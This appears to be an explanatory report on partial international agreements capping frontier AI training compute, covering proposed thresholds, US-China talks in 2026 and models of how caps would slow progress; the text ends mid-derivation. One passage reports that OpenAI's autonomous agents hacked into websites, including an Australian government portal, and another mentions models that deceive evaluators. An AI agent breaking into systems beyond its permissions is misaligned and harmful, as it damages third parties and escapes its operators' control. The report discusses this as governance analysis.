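# Partial international agreements on frontier AI training compute and how they would change AI development

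## What counts as a partial agreement, and what have governments agreed so far?

A partial international agreement on frontier AI is a deal in which governments restrict some of the work that goes into the most capable AI models and leave the rest unrestricted. One version would limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a single model. Another would set common conditions for releasing models to the public. Either would require less of governments than a halt to AI development, which is the attraction. The worry is that developers would work around the limit, or that it would lapse before doing any good. As of early December 2026, no government had accepted an international limit on training compute, so estimates of the effects rely on models of AI progress, the record of chip export controls, and older treaties on other subjects.

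### What training involves, and why compute is the target

A frontier model is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds the network huge amounts of text in short pieces called tokens, and the network predicts each next token. Software measures the error, called the loss, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. In post-training, developers train the network further on chosen examples and on human ratings of its answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and each success strengthens whatever led to it. The company then puts the model into service, where each answer to a user takes more computing, but far less than training did.

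Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). As a rule of thumb, pre-training a standard language model takes 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP, because each parameter is used in about two operations per token to make the prediction and about four more to work out the correction. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its pre-training took roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

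An outsider can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, the fraction of that speed actually used and the running time. For example, a cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, would perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP if it ran at 40% of peak for 90 days, a thousand times the GPT-3 figure.

Proposals for agreements target compute largely because it depends on physical hardware. Ideas spread through conversation and data can be copied at almost no cost, but 100,000 chips fill a building and draw a great deal of power. Few firms can supply them. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC depends on lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology,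 adds that officials can estimate the compute of a training run before it starts and verify it afterwards. Because frontier training costs millions of dollars, a rule with a high enough compute threshold does not affect universities and small companies.

Compute is still only a proxy for what a model can do. Loss falls smoothly as training compute rises, but practical abilities can arrive in jumps. During GPT-3's development, for example, early versions scored close to zero on arithmetic, and performance rose well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which makes gradual improvement look sudden. That is a fair point about the statistics, but regulators usually care whether the model gets the answer right. A government can use a FLOP count to estimate roughly how capable a model will be, but not to predict reliably which dangerous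 skills it will have.

There is also no agreed way to count training compute. According to the same article, the term usually means the final pre-training run alone, while the EU AI Act counts the compute used for everything that enhances the model before deployment, including synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The narrow count made sense when post-training used comparatively little compute. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, and a treaty that counted only pre-training would miss it.

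### Effective compute

Two developers with the same FLOP budget can train very different models if one has better methods. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by an efficiency factor, which is how many times more compute the methods of a reference year would have needed for the same result. Algorithmic progress is growth in that factor.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms contribute the equivalent of a doubling of training compute every nine months. If governments froze the largest training run at its present size for three years, better algorithms would still add four doublings at that rate, and the last model trained under the freeze would match one trained today on 16 times the compute. Without the freeze, training runs would also grow. The article puts the low end of the trend from 2010 to May 2024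 at fourfold a year, which would add six more doublings over the three years, so the freeze would prevent six of the ten doublings.

That sum leaves out the compute that algorithmic progress depends on. Researchers find better methods largely by trying them in many smaller training runs that never become products. The compute for these runs is called experiment compute. Compute therefore contributes directly, through the size of the final run, and indirectly, through the experiments that raise the efficiency factor. (AI systems that do research use the same chips. R&D compute covers training, experiments and AI research work, but not serving customers.) A limit on one model's training restricts only the direct contribution. It might even speed up the indirect one if developers used the idle chips for experiments, though some methods may need runs larger than the limit allows to show that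 they work. The net effect is one of the main points of disagreement about partial agreements.

### Four ways for an agreement to be partial

An agreement can be partial because only some countries join it. A deal between just the United States and China would cover the two leading AI powers but leave out France, where the developer Mistral is based, and any other country that wanted to host large data centres.

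An agreement can also be partial in the activities it covers. For example, it might cap the final training run but not limit experiments. A company could then keep its flagship model just under the cap and use the rest of its chips for research.

Researchers have proposed compute caps at very different levels, and the level determines whether a cap limits any training runs in its first years. If governments set a cap at ten times the compute of the largest run so far, and the compute used in the largest runs grows four- or fivefold a year, the cap would start to limit runs after about a year and a half.

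The last dimension is duration. The United States and China, the two most important governments, already make short-term agreements with each other. In October 2025 they suspended some of their tariffs and other trade measures against each other until 10 November 2026, and in September 2026 they extended the arrangement by two months, to 10 January 2027. A similarly short compute cap would give companies good reason to keep buying chips and wait for it to expire.

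A comprehensive agreement, by contrast, binds every state able to build frontier AI and covers chips, training and capability research together. It need not ban everything it covers, and if it expired after five years, it would still be partial in duration.

Compute caps and reporting thresholds are often confused because both are expressed in FLOP. A cap is a level that nobody may exceed, while a reporting threshold is a level above which duties begin. The best-known threshold is the EU AI Act's, at 10^25 FLOP. Above it, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangers and reduce them, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. It may then train a model a hundred times larger with the same duties. The imaginary cluster above would pass 10^25 FLOP in about three days, so a cap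 at that level would be drastic, whereas the threshold mostly requires paperwork and testing.

Licensing falls in between. Formally, it requires only an application, but if the authority refused every application, the requirement would have the same effect as a cap.

The United States also had a reporting threshold, set by President Biden's executive order of October 2023, until President Trump revoked the order. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends such thresholds as a filter for deciding which models need closer scrutiny. It also recommends a mechanism for updating them, because better algorithms let developers train more capable models without reaching the threshold. Lowering a threshold set by treaty would require the parties to renegotiate it, whereas a legislature can lower its own.

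### What exists now

No agreement between governments caps training compute. Governments have so far agreed on a dialogue, an emergency channel and an oral understanding about military decisions, nearly all of it in the autumn of 2026. The US government also has a voluntary accord with American companies.

Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead the dialogue between Beijing and Washington, according to *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果*, a Chinese Ministry of Commerce official's account of the trade talks of 20–23 September. They held a first round during those talks and promised another by the end of November. The White House then announced the dialogue in a fact sheet on Xi Jinping's state visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The fact sheet used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and said the purpose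 was to "exchange views on risks and benefits", as quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). China's own statement was one page long and gave little detail, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

The incident channel has a more definite purpose. OpenAI had acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche argues that if something similar happened between the United States and China, each government would need a fast way to assure the other that it had not ordered an attack. The investor Stephen Wu expresses doubts in the same article, asking whether the text defines an incident and who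 staffs each end of the line. Stan found no definition in the fact sheet. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", a position that would be hard to reconcile with a binding cap and inspections.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, September 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary, and no other country is a party to it. The companies could double the size of every training run without breaching it.

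The military understanding came out of the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC a day later that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to a Reuters report that The Straits Times published as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The evidence for this is thin, since no written statement from the talks contains it, as VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese version is broader and vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for AI to remain always under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat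 algoritmus*.

The new understanding between Trump and Xi goes further than the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It also concerns only the use of AI, so an army could comply and still train a model of any size.

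Other diplomacy has also addressed military uses of AI. In November the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers issued a joint statement supporting multilateral governance of military AI with a role for the United Nations, as Sada El-Balad reported in *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*.

A limit on training would be a bigger step for both governments than any of this, and their rivalry is only part of the reason. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that China's binding rules apply when a company offers an AI service to the public. Regulators can then review the training data and algorithms, but no outside evaluator has continuing access while a model is in development. China's newer safety framework mentions models that improve themselves or deceive their evaluators, but it is guidance without legal force.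 Zhao also expects Beijing to weigh the competitive effect of any American safety proposal bundled with measures to preserve the US lead. The US Commerce Department can't have helped when it tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips rented in overseas data centres, three days before the November meeting in Shenzhen.

The newest commitment is the least defined. On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails" on AI. NPR's report, carried by KJZZ as *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), called this a new move for a president who had resisted regulation. It found no details on content or timing. VOA reports that at the summit in Shenzhen that same week, Trump had declared US opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". The guardrails could include a limit on training, but no public information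 suggests that they will. Bessent said he hoped to use the November dialogue to compare methods for testing models before release and for keeping humans in command.

Both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date of that dialogue, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as upcoming. No account of the meeting had surfaced by early December, so it is unclear whether it took place. The Straits Times, in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expects Trump and Xi to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Before the Shenzhen summit, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

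## What compute limits have been proposed, and when would they bind?

Researchers have worked out compute caps in much more detail than governments have discussed them, and the highest cap they propose is a thousand times the lowest. A cap binds when it forces a developer to train with less compute than it otherwise would. The lowest proposed cap would have bound as soon as it took effect. In early 2025 the highest seemed to leave developers plenty of room, but it may no longer do so.

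### The proposed thresholds

The strictest proposed limit would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. It comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. They want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt to progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt might have to last decades.

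In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre also wants to stop AI that is autonomous, general-purpose and smarter than humans. But he wants developers to keep building powerful tools, which helps explain why his cap is a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP. *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, proposes the same cap. Miotti had earlier co-written the draft text of *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which would ban developing AI systems above a set amount of compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, describes a "Compute Pause Button" and covers how it would work in far more detail than the number that would trigger it.

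*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the figures from these four proposals side by side. The table below follows that list except where the original texts differ. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at its peak, so 10^19 FLOP/s is roughly the peak speed of 10,000 H100s.

| Proposal | Ban on training runs above | Licence or monitoring for runs above | Ban on hardware speed above | Licence or monitoring for hardware above |
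|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for further training of existing models) | 10^22 FLOP | none | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | no firm figure; 10^25 FLOP as an example | none | no firm figure; 10^20 FLOP/s as an example | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s, for running models | 10^18 FLOP/s |

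Koopmanschap and Barten list 10^25 FLOP as a level above which Al Ramiah and colleagues would prohibit training. In their earlier paper, Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP/s as examples from regulatory proposals, and say that crossing them would "trigger higher scrutiny". Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so the later one may reflect what the group intended, but the earlier one doesn't commit them to a ban at that level. The Miotti figures are as Koopmanschap and Barten report them.

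An appendix to *Keep the Future Human* applies the speed limit in the last row, 10^20 FLOP/s, to inference, the running of a finished model. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with a trillion parameters could generate at most 50 million tokens a second under that limit. This restricts how much work an AI system can do at once, whereas a training cap is meant to limit how capable the system becomes.

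Miotti and Aguirre would each require a licence for training runs that use more than 10^25 FLOP but fall below their proposed bans. The EU AI Act also uses 10^25 FLOP as its threshold for systemic risk. Miotti and colleagues would also require a licence for any modification that makes an existing model more capable, no matter how little compute it uses.

### When would each cap bind?

Developers often keep their training compute secret, so comparisons with real models rely on estimates. Scher and colleagues give figures for DeepSeek-V3 and for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Other published estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26.

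| Model | Estimated training compute | Under a 10^24 cap | Under a 10^25 cap | Under a 10^27 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 20 times over | twice over | allowed |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3 times over | allowed | allowed |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 5 times over | allowed | allowed |
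| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 500 times over | 50 times over | allowed, at half the cap |

A cap at 10^24 FLOP would bind from the first day, because Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had already passed that level by mid-2025. They chose a low cap deliberately. They argue that nobody knows how much compute produces dangerous abilities and that a cap set too high could do enormous harm, so it should leave a buffer for better algorithms. As a precedent, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits low enough that the naval powers had to scrap dozens of warships.

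If the largest training run so far used R FLOP and the largest runs grow by a factor of g each year, they reach a cap of C FLOP after ln(C/R) / ln(g) years. A cap of 10^27 FLOP is twice Grok 4's compute, so starting from Grok 4, the largest runs would reach it in about five months with fivefold annual growth (ln 2 / ln 5 = 0.43 years) or six months with fourfold growth. Compute rose 25-fold between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Grok 4 in July 2025, or about fourfold a year, so the slower rate fits these two models better.

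At either growth rate, the largest runs passed 10^27 FLOP around the start of 2026 and would be using roughly 4 or 5 × 10^27 by early December 2026. A 10^27 cap adopted now would cut the largest runs by about three-quarters. To leave developers one more year of growth, governments would have to set the cap at about 2 × 10^28.

This is an extrapolation from one estimate for a mid-2025 model, and it could easily be off by several months, since the largest runs depend on when a few very large clusters come online. Still, Aguirre published his proposal in March 2025, when 10^27 FLOP was well above the frontier. Negotiators who copied that number into a treaty two years later could impose a much stricter limit than he intended, perhaps without meaning to.

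### Limits on speed

A limit on hardware speed can bind well before a limit on total compute. Miotti and colleagues propose limits of 10^27 FLOP in total and 10^19 FLOP/s. If the chips ran at 10^19 FLOP/s the whole time, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take 10^8 seconds, or about 3.2 years. If the limit applied to peak speed and the developer achieved 40% of it, the run would take nearly eight years, and its methods would be badly out of date by the end.

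In six months, hardware at the same limit could perform at most 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, less than a third of the estimate for Grok 4. The speed limit would therefore have prevented xAI from training the model in a normal amount of time, even though the 10^27 FLOP cap is twice Grok 4's estimated compute. Hardware at the proposal's licensing level of 10^17 FLOP/s would also take 3.2 years to reach the licensing level for training runs, 10^25 FLOP, so in practice a developer would need a licence for its hardware long before it needed one for its training run.

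If the speed limit were ten times higher, at 10^20 FLOP/s, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take 116 days at full speed, or about 290 days at 40% of that speed. Many developers would be willing to wait that long, so the total cap would be the limit that binds.

Speed limits are easier to check than limits on a run's total compute, because inspectors can work out a cluster's peak speed by counting its chips, whereas they have to add up the total over months. But a developer can get around a speed limit by splitting a run between several sites that are each below it. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite DeepMind research in which distributed training produced comparable models with about a hundredth of the usual communication capacity between chips. A speed limit therefore needs a rule for when separate chips count as one cluster. Scher and colleagues count them together if they are in the same place, if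 fast connections link them, or if they work on the same task over a network.

### Capping a run, a developer or a country

Most thresholds so far apply to a single training run or a single cluster. Governments could instead cap all the compute a developer uses for R&D, or the number of chips in a country. The effects would be very different, even if the caps looked similar.

A company that runs 100,000 H100s at 40% of peak for a year would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. If governments cap each training run at 10^26 FLOP, the company can train twelve models at the cap, or train one and spend the other 92% of its compute on experiments. If they instead cap the company's total R&D compute at 10^26 FLOP a year, it has to use more than nine-tenths of its capacity to serve customers or leave it idle. It also has to choose between a larger final run and more experiments, which it doesn't have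 to do under the per-run cap.

A per-run cap depends heavily on what counts as a run. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that a developer could split a large run into smaller ones that each stay under the limit. One remedy they discuss is a secure processor attached to each AI chip, which would issue a "receipt" for the computation behind each intermediate result. Inspectors could then add up all the computation that went into the final model. Such processors don't exist yet and would take several years to develop.

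The proposals also differ in which compute they count. *Keep the Future Human* has the broadest definition, covering data preparation, the main training run, fine-tuning, and the compute other AI models used to generate training data. Scher and colleagues count any process that adjusts a model's parameters, including reinforcement learning and large searches for good training settings. That would cover some experiments, but it seems to leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data.

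If a cap applies to a developer's total compute, the developer gains nothing by reporting one training run as ten, but officials would have to define what counts as a single developer. A company could spread the work over subsidiaries or a friendly partner, so officials would need rules on ownership and collaboration like those in tax or competition law. They would also have to separate the compute used for research from the compute used to serve customers, since both run on the same chips.

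A national chip cap avoids both problems because it applies regardless of who owns the chips or what they are used for. But it is an imprecise way to limit frontier models. A country allowed one million H100s could reach 10^27 FLOP in 29 days if it used all of them for one run at 40% of peak performance. One million is a small allowance for a major AI power, since Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. So a cap tight enough to hurt ordinary AI services might still permit a training run larger than Grok 4's.

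Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose production quotas, modelled partly on the US Drug Enforcement Administration's annual quotas for controlled substances. These would slow the growth of the world's chip stock but would not affect existing chips. Another of their mechanisms gives each chip a FLOP budget, after which the chip stops until an authority renews its licence. This wouldn't cap a training run by itself either, since 100,000 chips with budgets of 10^22 FLOP each have a combined 10^27 FLOP. To cap a run, the authority would have to coordinate the budgets.

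### What a comprehensive agreement contains, and what a partial one would drop

Scher and colleagues combine limits on training runs, clusters, chip production and research in a single draft treaty. The treaty is a good benchmark for partial agreements because each provision is meant to close a gap the others leave. They describe their numbers as guesses that negotiators would need to revise.

The proposed treaty would also monitor training runs between 10^22 FLOP and the ban at 10^24. Before starting such a run, a developer would have to provide its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. One purpose of the monitoring is to help the treaty's technical body learn what a given amount of compute can now achieve, so that it can adjust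 the limits. In an emergency, the body's director could immediately change a threshold for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the change. The technical body could also exempt safe applications, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

A partial agreement could keep a cap and replace this band with only a duty to report. This would be much easier to negotiate because neither government would give the other a veto over its companies' training runs, but the parties would learn less about how quickly the cap was becoming less effective.

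The draft limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP. It lets companies keep running these models, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. But if a partial agreement covered only new models, the leading companies would keep training their old ones. xAI, for example, could keep improving Grok 4 with reinforcement learning. Under the draft, xAI could use only about one five-thousandth of the compute that went into the original. The limit on further training matters most when the cap on new models is low, because new models under a 10^24 FLOP cap would start out far behind the existing ones.

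Chip consolidation is meant to make the training limits enforceable. Within 120 days, governments would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of this size, using 8-bit arithmetic at half its peak speed, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Breaking the main ban with a hidden cluster just under the limit would therefore be very slow. The protection is weaker for existing models, since the same cluster could use up the 10^23 FLOP allowance in about ten weeks.

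A partial agreement with a high cap could omit most of this. To finish a 10^27 run in one year at 40% of peak speed, a developer would need about 80,000 H100s, and a facility that large would be hard to hide. A 10^24 run would need only about 80, which is why a low cap requires such intrusive inspection. The draft provides for tracking new chips from the factory. It also allows limits on annual chip production, so that no country can stockpile hardware and then leave the agreement. Those limits would be costly for chipmakers and cloud companies, and a short-term deal would probably omit them.

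The most contentious provision bans research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also bans research on better AI chips and on training across scattered sites, because both would make violations harder to detect. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that without the ban AI would keep improving through better algorithms.

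That argument is a serious problem for partial agreements, because the research ban is probably the first thing negotiators would give up. It would intrude most on individual scientists' work, and it is hard to verify because a few people with ordinary computers can pursue a new idea. Scher and colleagues would reach the full treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building, so their plan would also pass through partial agreements.

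## How much would limiting compute slow AI progress?

If an agreement limits compute but doesn't ban capability research, its value depends on how fast AI would still improve. In the main published model, a cap on single training runs slows progress to a little less than half its current pace. A freeze on all R&D compute slows it further, and the pace keeps falling. Both results assume that a shortage of chips, rather than of researchers, limits research. That assumption is open to doubt now that AI systems do some of the research.

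### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

Estimating a slowdown requires a measure of progress. Most recent work uses the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR pays experienced professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time the humans needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

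In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour time horizon means that a model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. That person is more like a new hire than someone who knows the project. The model usually finishes the tasks several times faster, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for two hours on its own. The tasks come with complete instructions and answers that software can check, and models do worse on messier work.

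From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, and it has grown faster since. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists a horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and twelve hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

### From compute to time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model that connects this trend to compute. It starts from two assumptions. The first is that the time horizon depends only on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, A. The second concerns how algorithms improve:

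growth rate of A = constant × E^a / A^b

E is experiment compute. The exponent a measures how much research speeds up with more experiments, and b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

Growth rates of multiplied quantities add up, so effective compute grows at the rate of C plus the rate of A. If a 1% gain in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by γ%, then:

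growth of horizon = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

When experiment compute E grows steadily, A ends up growing a/b times as fast as E, because E^a and A^b settle at the same growth rate. If E^a grows faster than A^b, the fraction in the first equation rises and algorithms improve faster, until A^b grows just as fast. If E^a grows more slowly, the fraction falls and algorithmic progress slows until the two rates match.

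Finally, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of R&D compute. Both then grow at the same rate g, and the result is:

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + a/b) × g

If R&D compute grows half as fast, the time horizon eventually grows half as fast too. Algorithmic progress slows with a delay. At recent growth rates, half of this adjustment takes months, but it takes longer when compute grows slowly, so a two-year agreement could expire before algorithmic progress had fully slowed.

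The proportionality holds only if γ is constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer this from the steady growth of both compute and time horizons from 2019 to 2025. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because research staff and spending also grew steadily over those years, and any two steadily growing quantities have a constant ratio of growth rates, whether or not one causes the other. The claim that compute caused the growth in time horizons comes from the assumed equations.

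### How well the model fits the data

Researchers can test one prediction before compute growth slows. Within a family of models built with the same methods but different amounts of compute, a plot of log time horizon against log training compute should be a straight line, with the same slope for every family. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 are suitable families because each comes in several sizes with nearly identical training methods. Whitfill and colleagues collected 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute. They measured the Llama models' horizons on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and estimated the other horizons from scores on other benchmarks.

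A single slope fits fairly well, explaining 90.6% of the variation that remains once each combination of family and benchmark has its own starting level. The trend flattens at the top, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama on the same text, which left the largest version short of data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this by counting only the compute that a well-balanced run would have needed to reach the same loss, and the slope then explained 94.9% of the remaining variation. The corrected slope gives γ ≈ 0.454, so a tenfold increase in effective compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times longer.

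The model's prediction also fits OpenAI's record reasonably well. Whitfill and colleagues cite an a/b estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI, so the model predicts that the time horizon should grow 0.454 × 1.95 = 0.89 times as fast as R&D compute. In OpenAI's record, the two grew at nearly the same rate. However, two families are limited evidence, and both date from 2024, before developers put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning.

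Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's September 2025 forecast of its own spending, in which compute grows at about the old rate until 2028 and then slows. The slowdown would delay the point at which AI models complete one-month tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. Reaching 80% reliability on those tasks would take seven years longer than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after compute growth slows.

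The delays would be longer if returns to compute are diminishing. A curve that bends downwards fits the 30 data points slightly better (R-squared 0.972), and under that curve AI would reach 50% reliability on one-week tasks seven years late instead of two.

OpenAI's forecast involved no treaty. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow without one, because every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a very large data centre takes one to three years, and building a new chip factory takes four or five. An agreement can only prevent growth that would otherwise have happened, so comparing growth under an agreement with the past trend overstates the agreement's effect.

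### Capping single runs, or freezing everything

The results below are calculated by applying Whitfill and colleagues' equations to two simple agreements. Whitfill and colleagues didn't model an agreement themselves, so these results are not published forecasts.

In the first agreement, governments cap the compute of each training run, and experiment compute keeps growing as before. Progress then comes only from algorithms, which keep improving at the old rate. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that rate at 3.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year. Progress would therefore continue at ln 3.5 / (ln 3.5 + ln 5) = 1.25 / 2.86, or 44%, of its previous pace. A time horizon that used to double every seven months would double every sixteen.

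The 44% figure is quite uncertain. The 95% interval for algorithmic progress runs from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold a year, which gives a remaining share of 29% to 69%.

In the second agreement, governments freeze all R&D compute, so E stays constant too. The equation for algorithms then has the solution:

A(t) = A(0) × (1 + b × r₀ × t)^(1/b)

Here t is the time in years and r₀ is the growth rate when the freeze begins, 1.25. The value of b is uncertain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.01, an average of estimates for three subfields of AI. Those estimates treat research labour as the input, so they don't strictly apply to experiments, but they are the best available. With b = 1, algorithms keep improving by the same absolute amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage, so progress is no longer exponential. The pace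 starts at 44% of the old trend, falls to 19% after one year and reaches 6% after five.

The table shows how many times longer the time horizon becomes in each case, with γ = 0.454.

| Years after the limit begins | No limit | Single runs capped | All R&D compute frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 49 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 660 | 17 | 2.5 |

After five years, a company that starts with a twelve-hour horizon would reach about four working years with no limit, about five working weeks under a cap on single runs, and 30 hours under the freeze. If b is 0.5 or 2 instead of 1, the last figure in the frozen column becomes 3.6 or 1.8, which doesn't change the comparison much.

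A freeze on compute would slow progress somewhat less if the number of human researchers kept growing. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add staff to their model, giving it two-thirds of the weight in research, and cite an estimate that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. If that growth continued through a freeze, progress would settle at about an eighth of its previous pace instead of fading towards zero.

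### Cutting compute below today's level

A deeper limit would take compute away from developers. In the AI Futures Model, a simulation from the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, a tenfold cut in R&D compute makes AI progress about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The cut applies in equal proportion to final training runs, experiments and AI systems that do research.

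This estimate compares a cut in compute with a freeze. If compute drops to a tenth when AI reaches some milestone and then stays there, reaching the next milestone takes six times as long as it would if compute and staff had simply stopped growing at that point. Compared with the current trend, in which compute keeps growing, the slowdown would be larger still.

The estimated slowdown depends on how a model of AI progress counts past training. Suppose a company has used 100 units of training compute with today's algorithms. Over the next year, its algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient, while the compute it uses for training falls from 100 units a year to 10. A model that treats training compute as a stock multiplies all of it by the new efficiency, so the company ends up with 110 × 3.5 = 385 units of effective compute, almost four times what it had. But the new algorithms can't improve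 training that the company has already finished. A model that treats training compute as a flow multiplies each unit by the efficiency of the algorithms in use at the time, which gives 100 + 10 × 3.5 = 135 units, an increase of about a third.

Dividing the stock by ten would be wrong in the other direction. The company would still have its best models and could train them further, but this calculation would immediately reduce effective compute tenfold, as if the company had deleted them.

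The AI Futures estimate treats training as a flow of compute over time, whereas the Whitfill model multiplies all training compute by current efficiency. The Whitfill approach is reasonable for a cap near today's level, because a developer can repeat a full-sized run every year or so with its latest algorithms. After a tenfold cut in compute, a run of that size would take ten times as long, so the developer could no longer repeat it that often.

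A reconstruction from the model's assumptions shows roughly where the sixfold figure comes from. Algorithms follow the same law as before, so with constant experiment compute E, their efficiency eventually rises in proportion to (E^a × t)^(1/b). Each year the developer adds effective compute equal to T, the training compute it spends that year, times this efficiency. Summed over time:

effective compute ∝ T × E^(a/b) × t^((1+b)/b)

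To find how long the developer needs to reach a given level, solve for t:

t ∝ T^(−b/(1+b)) × E^(−a/(1+b))

Dividing both T and E by k multiplies the time by:

N = k^((a+b)/(1+b))

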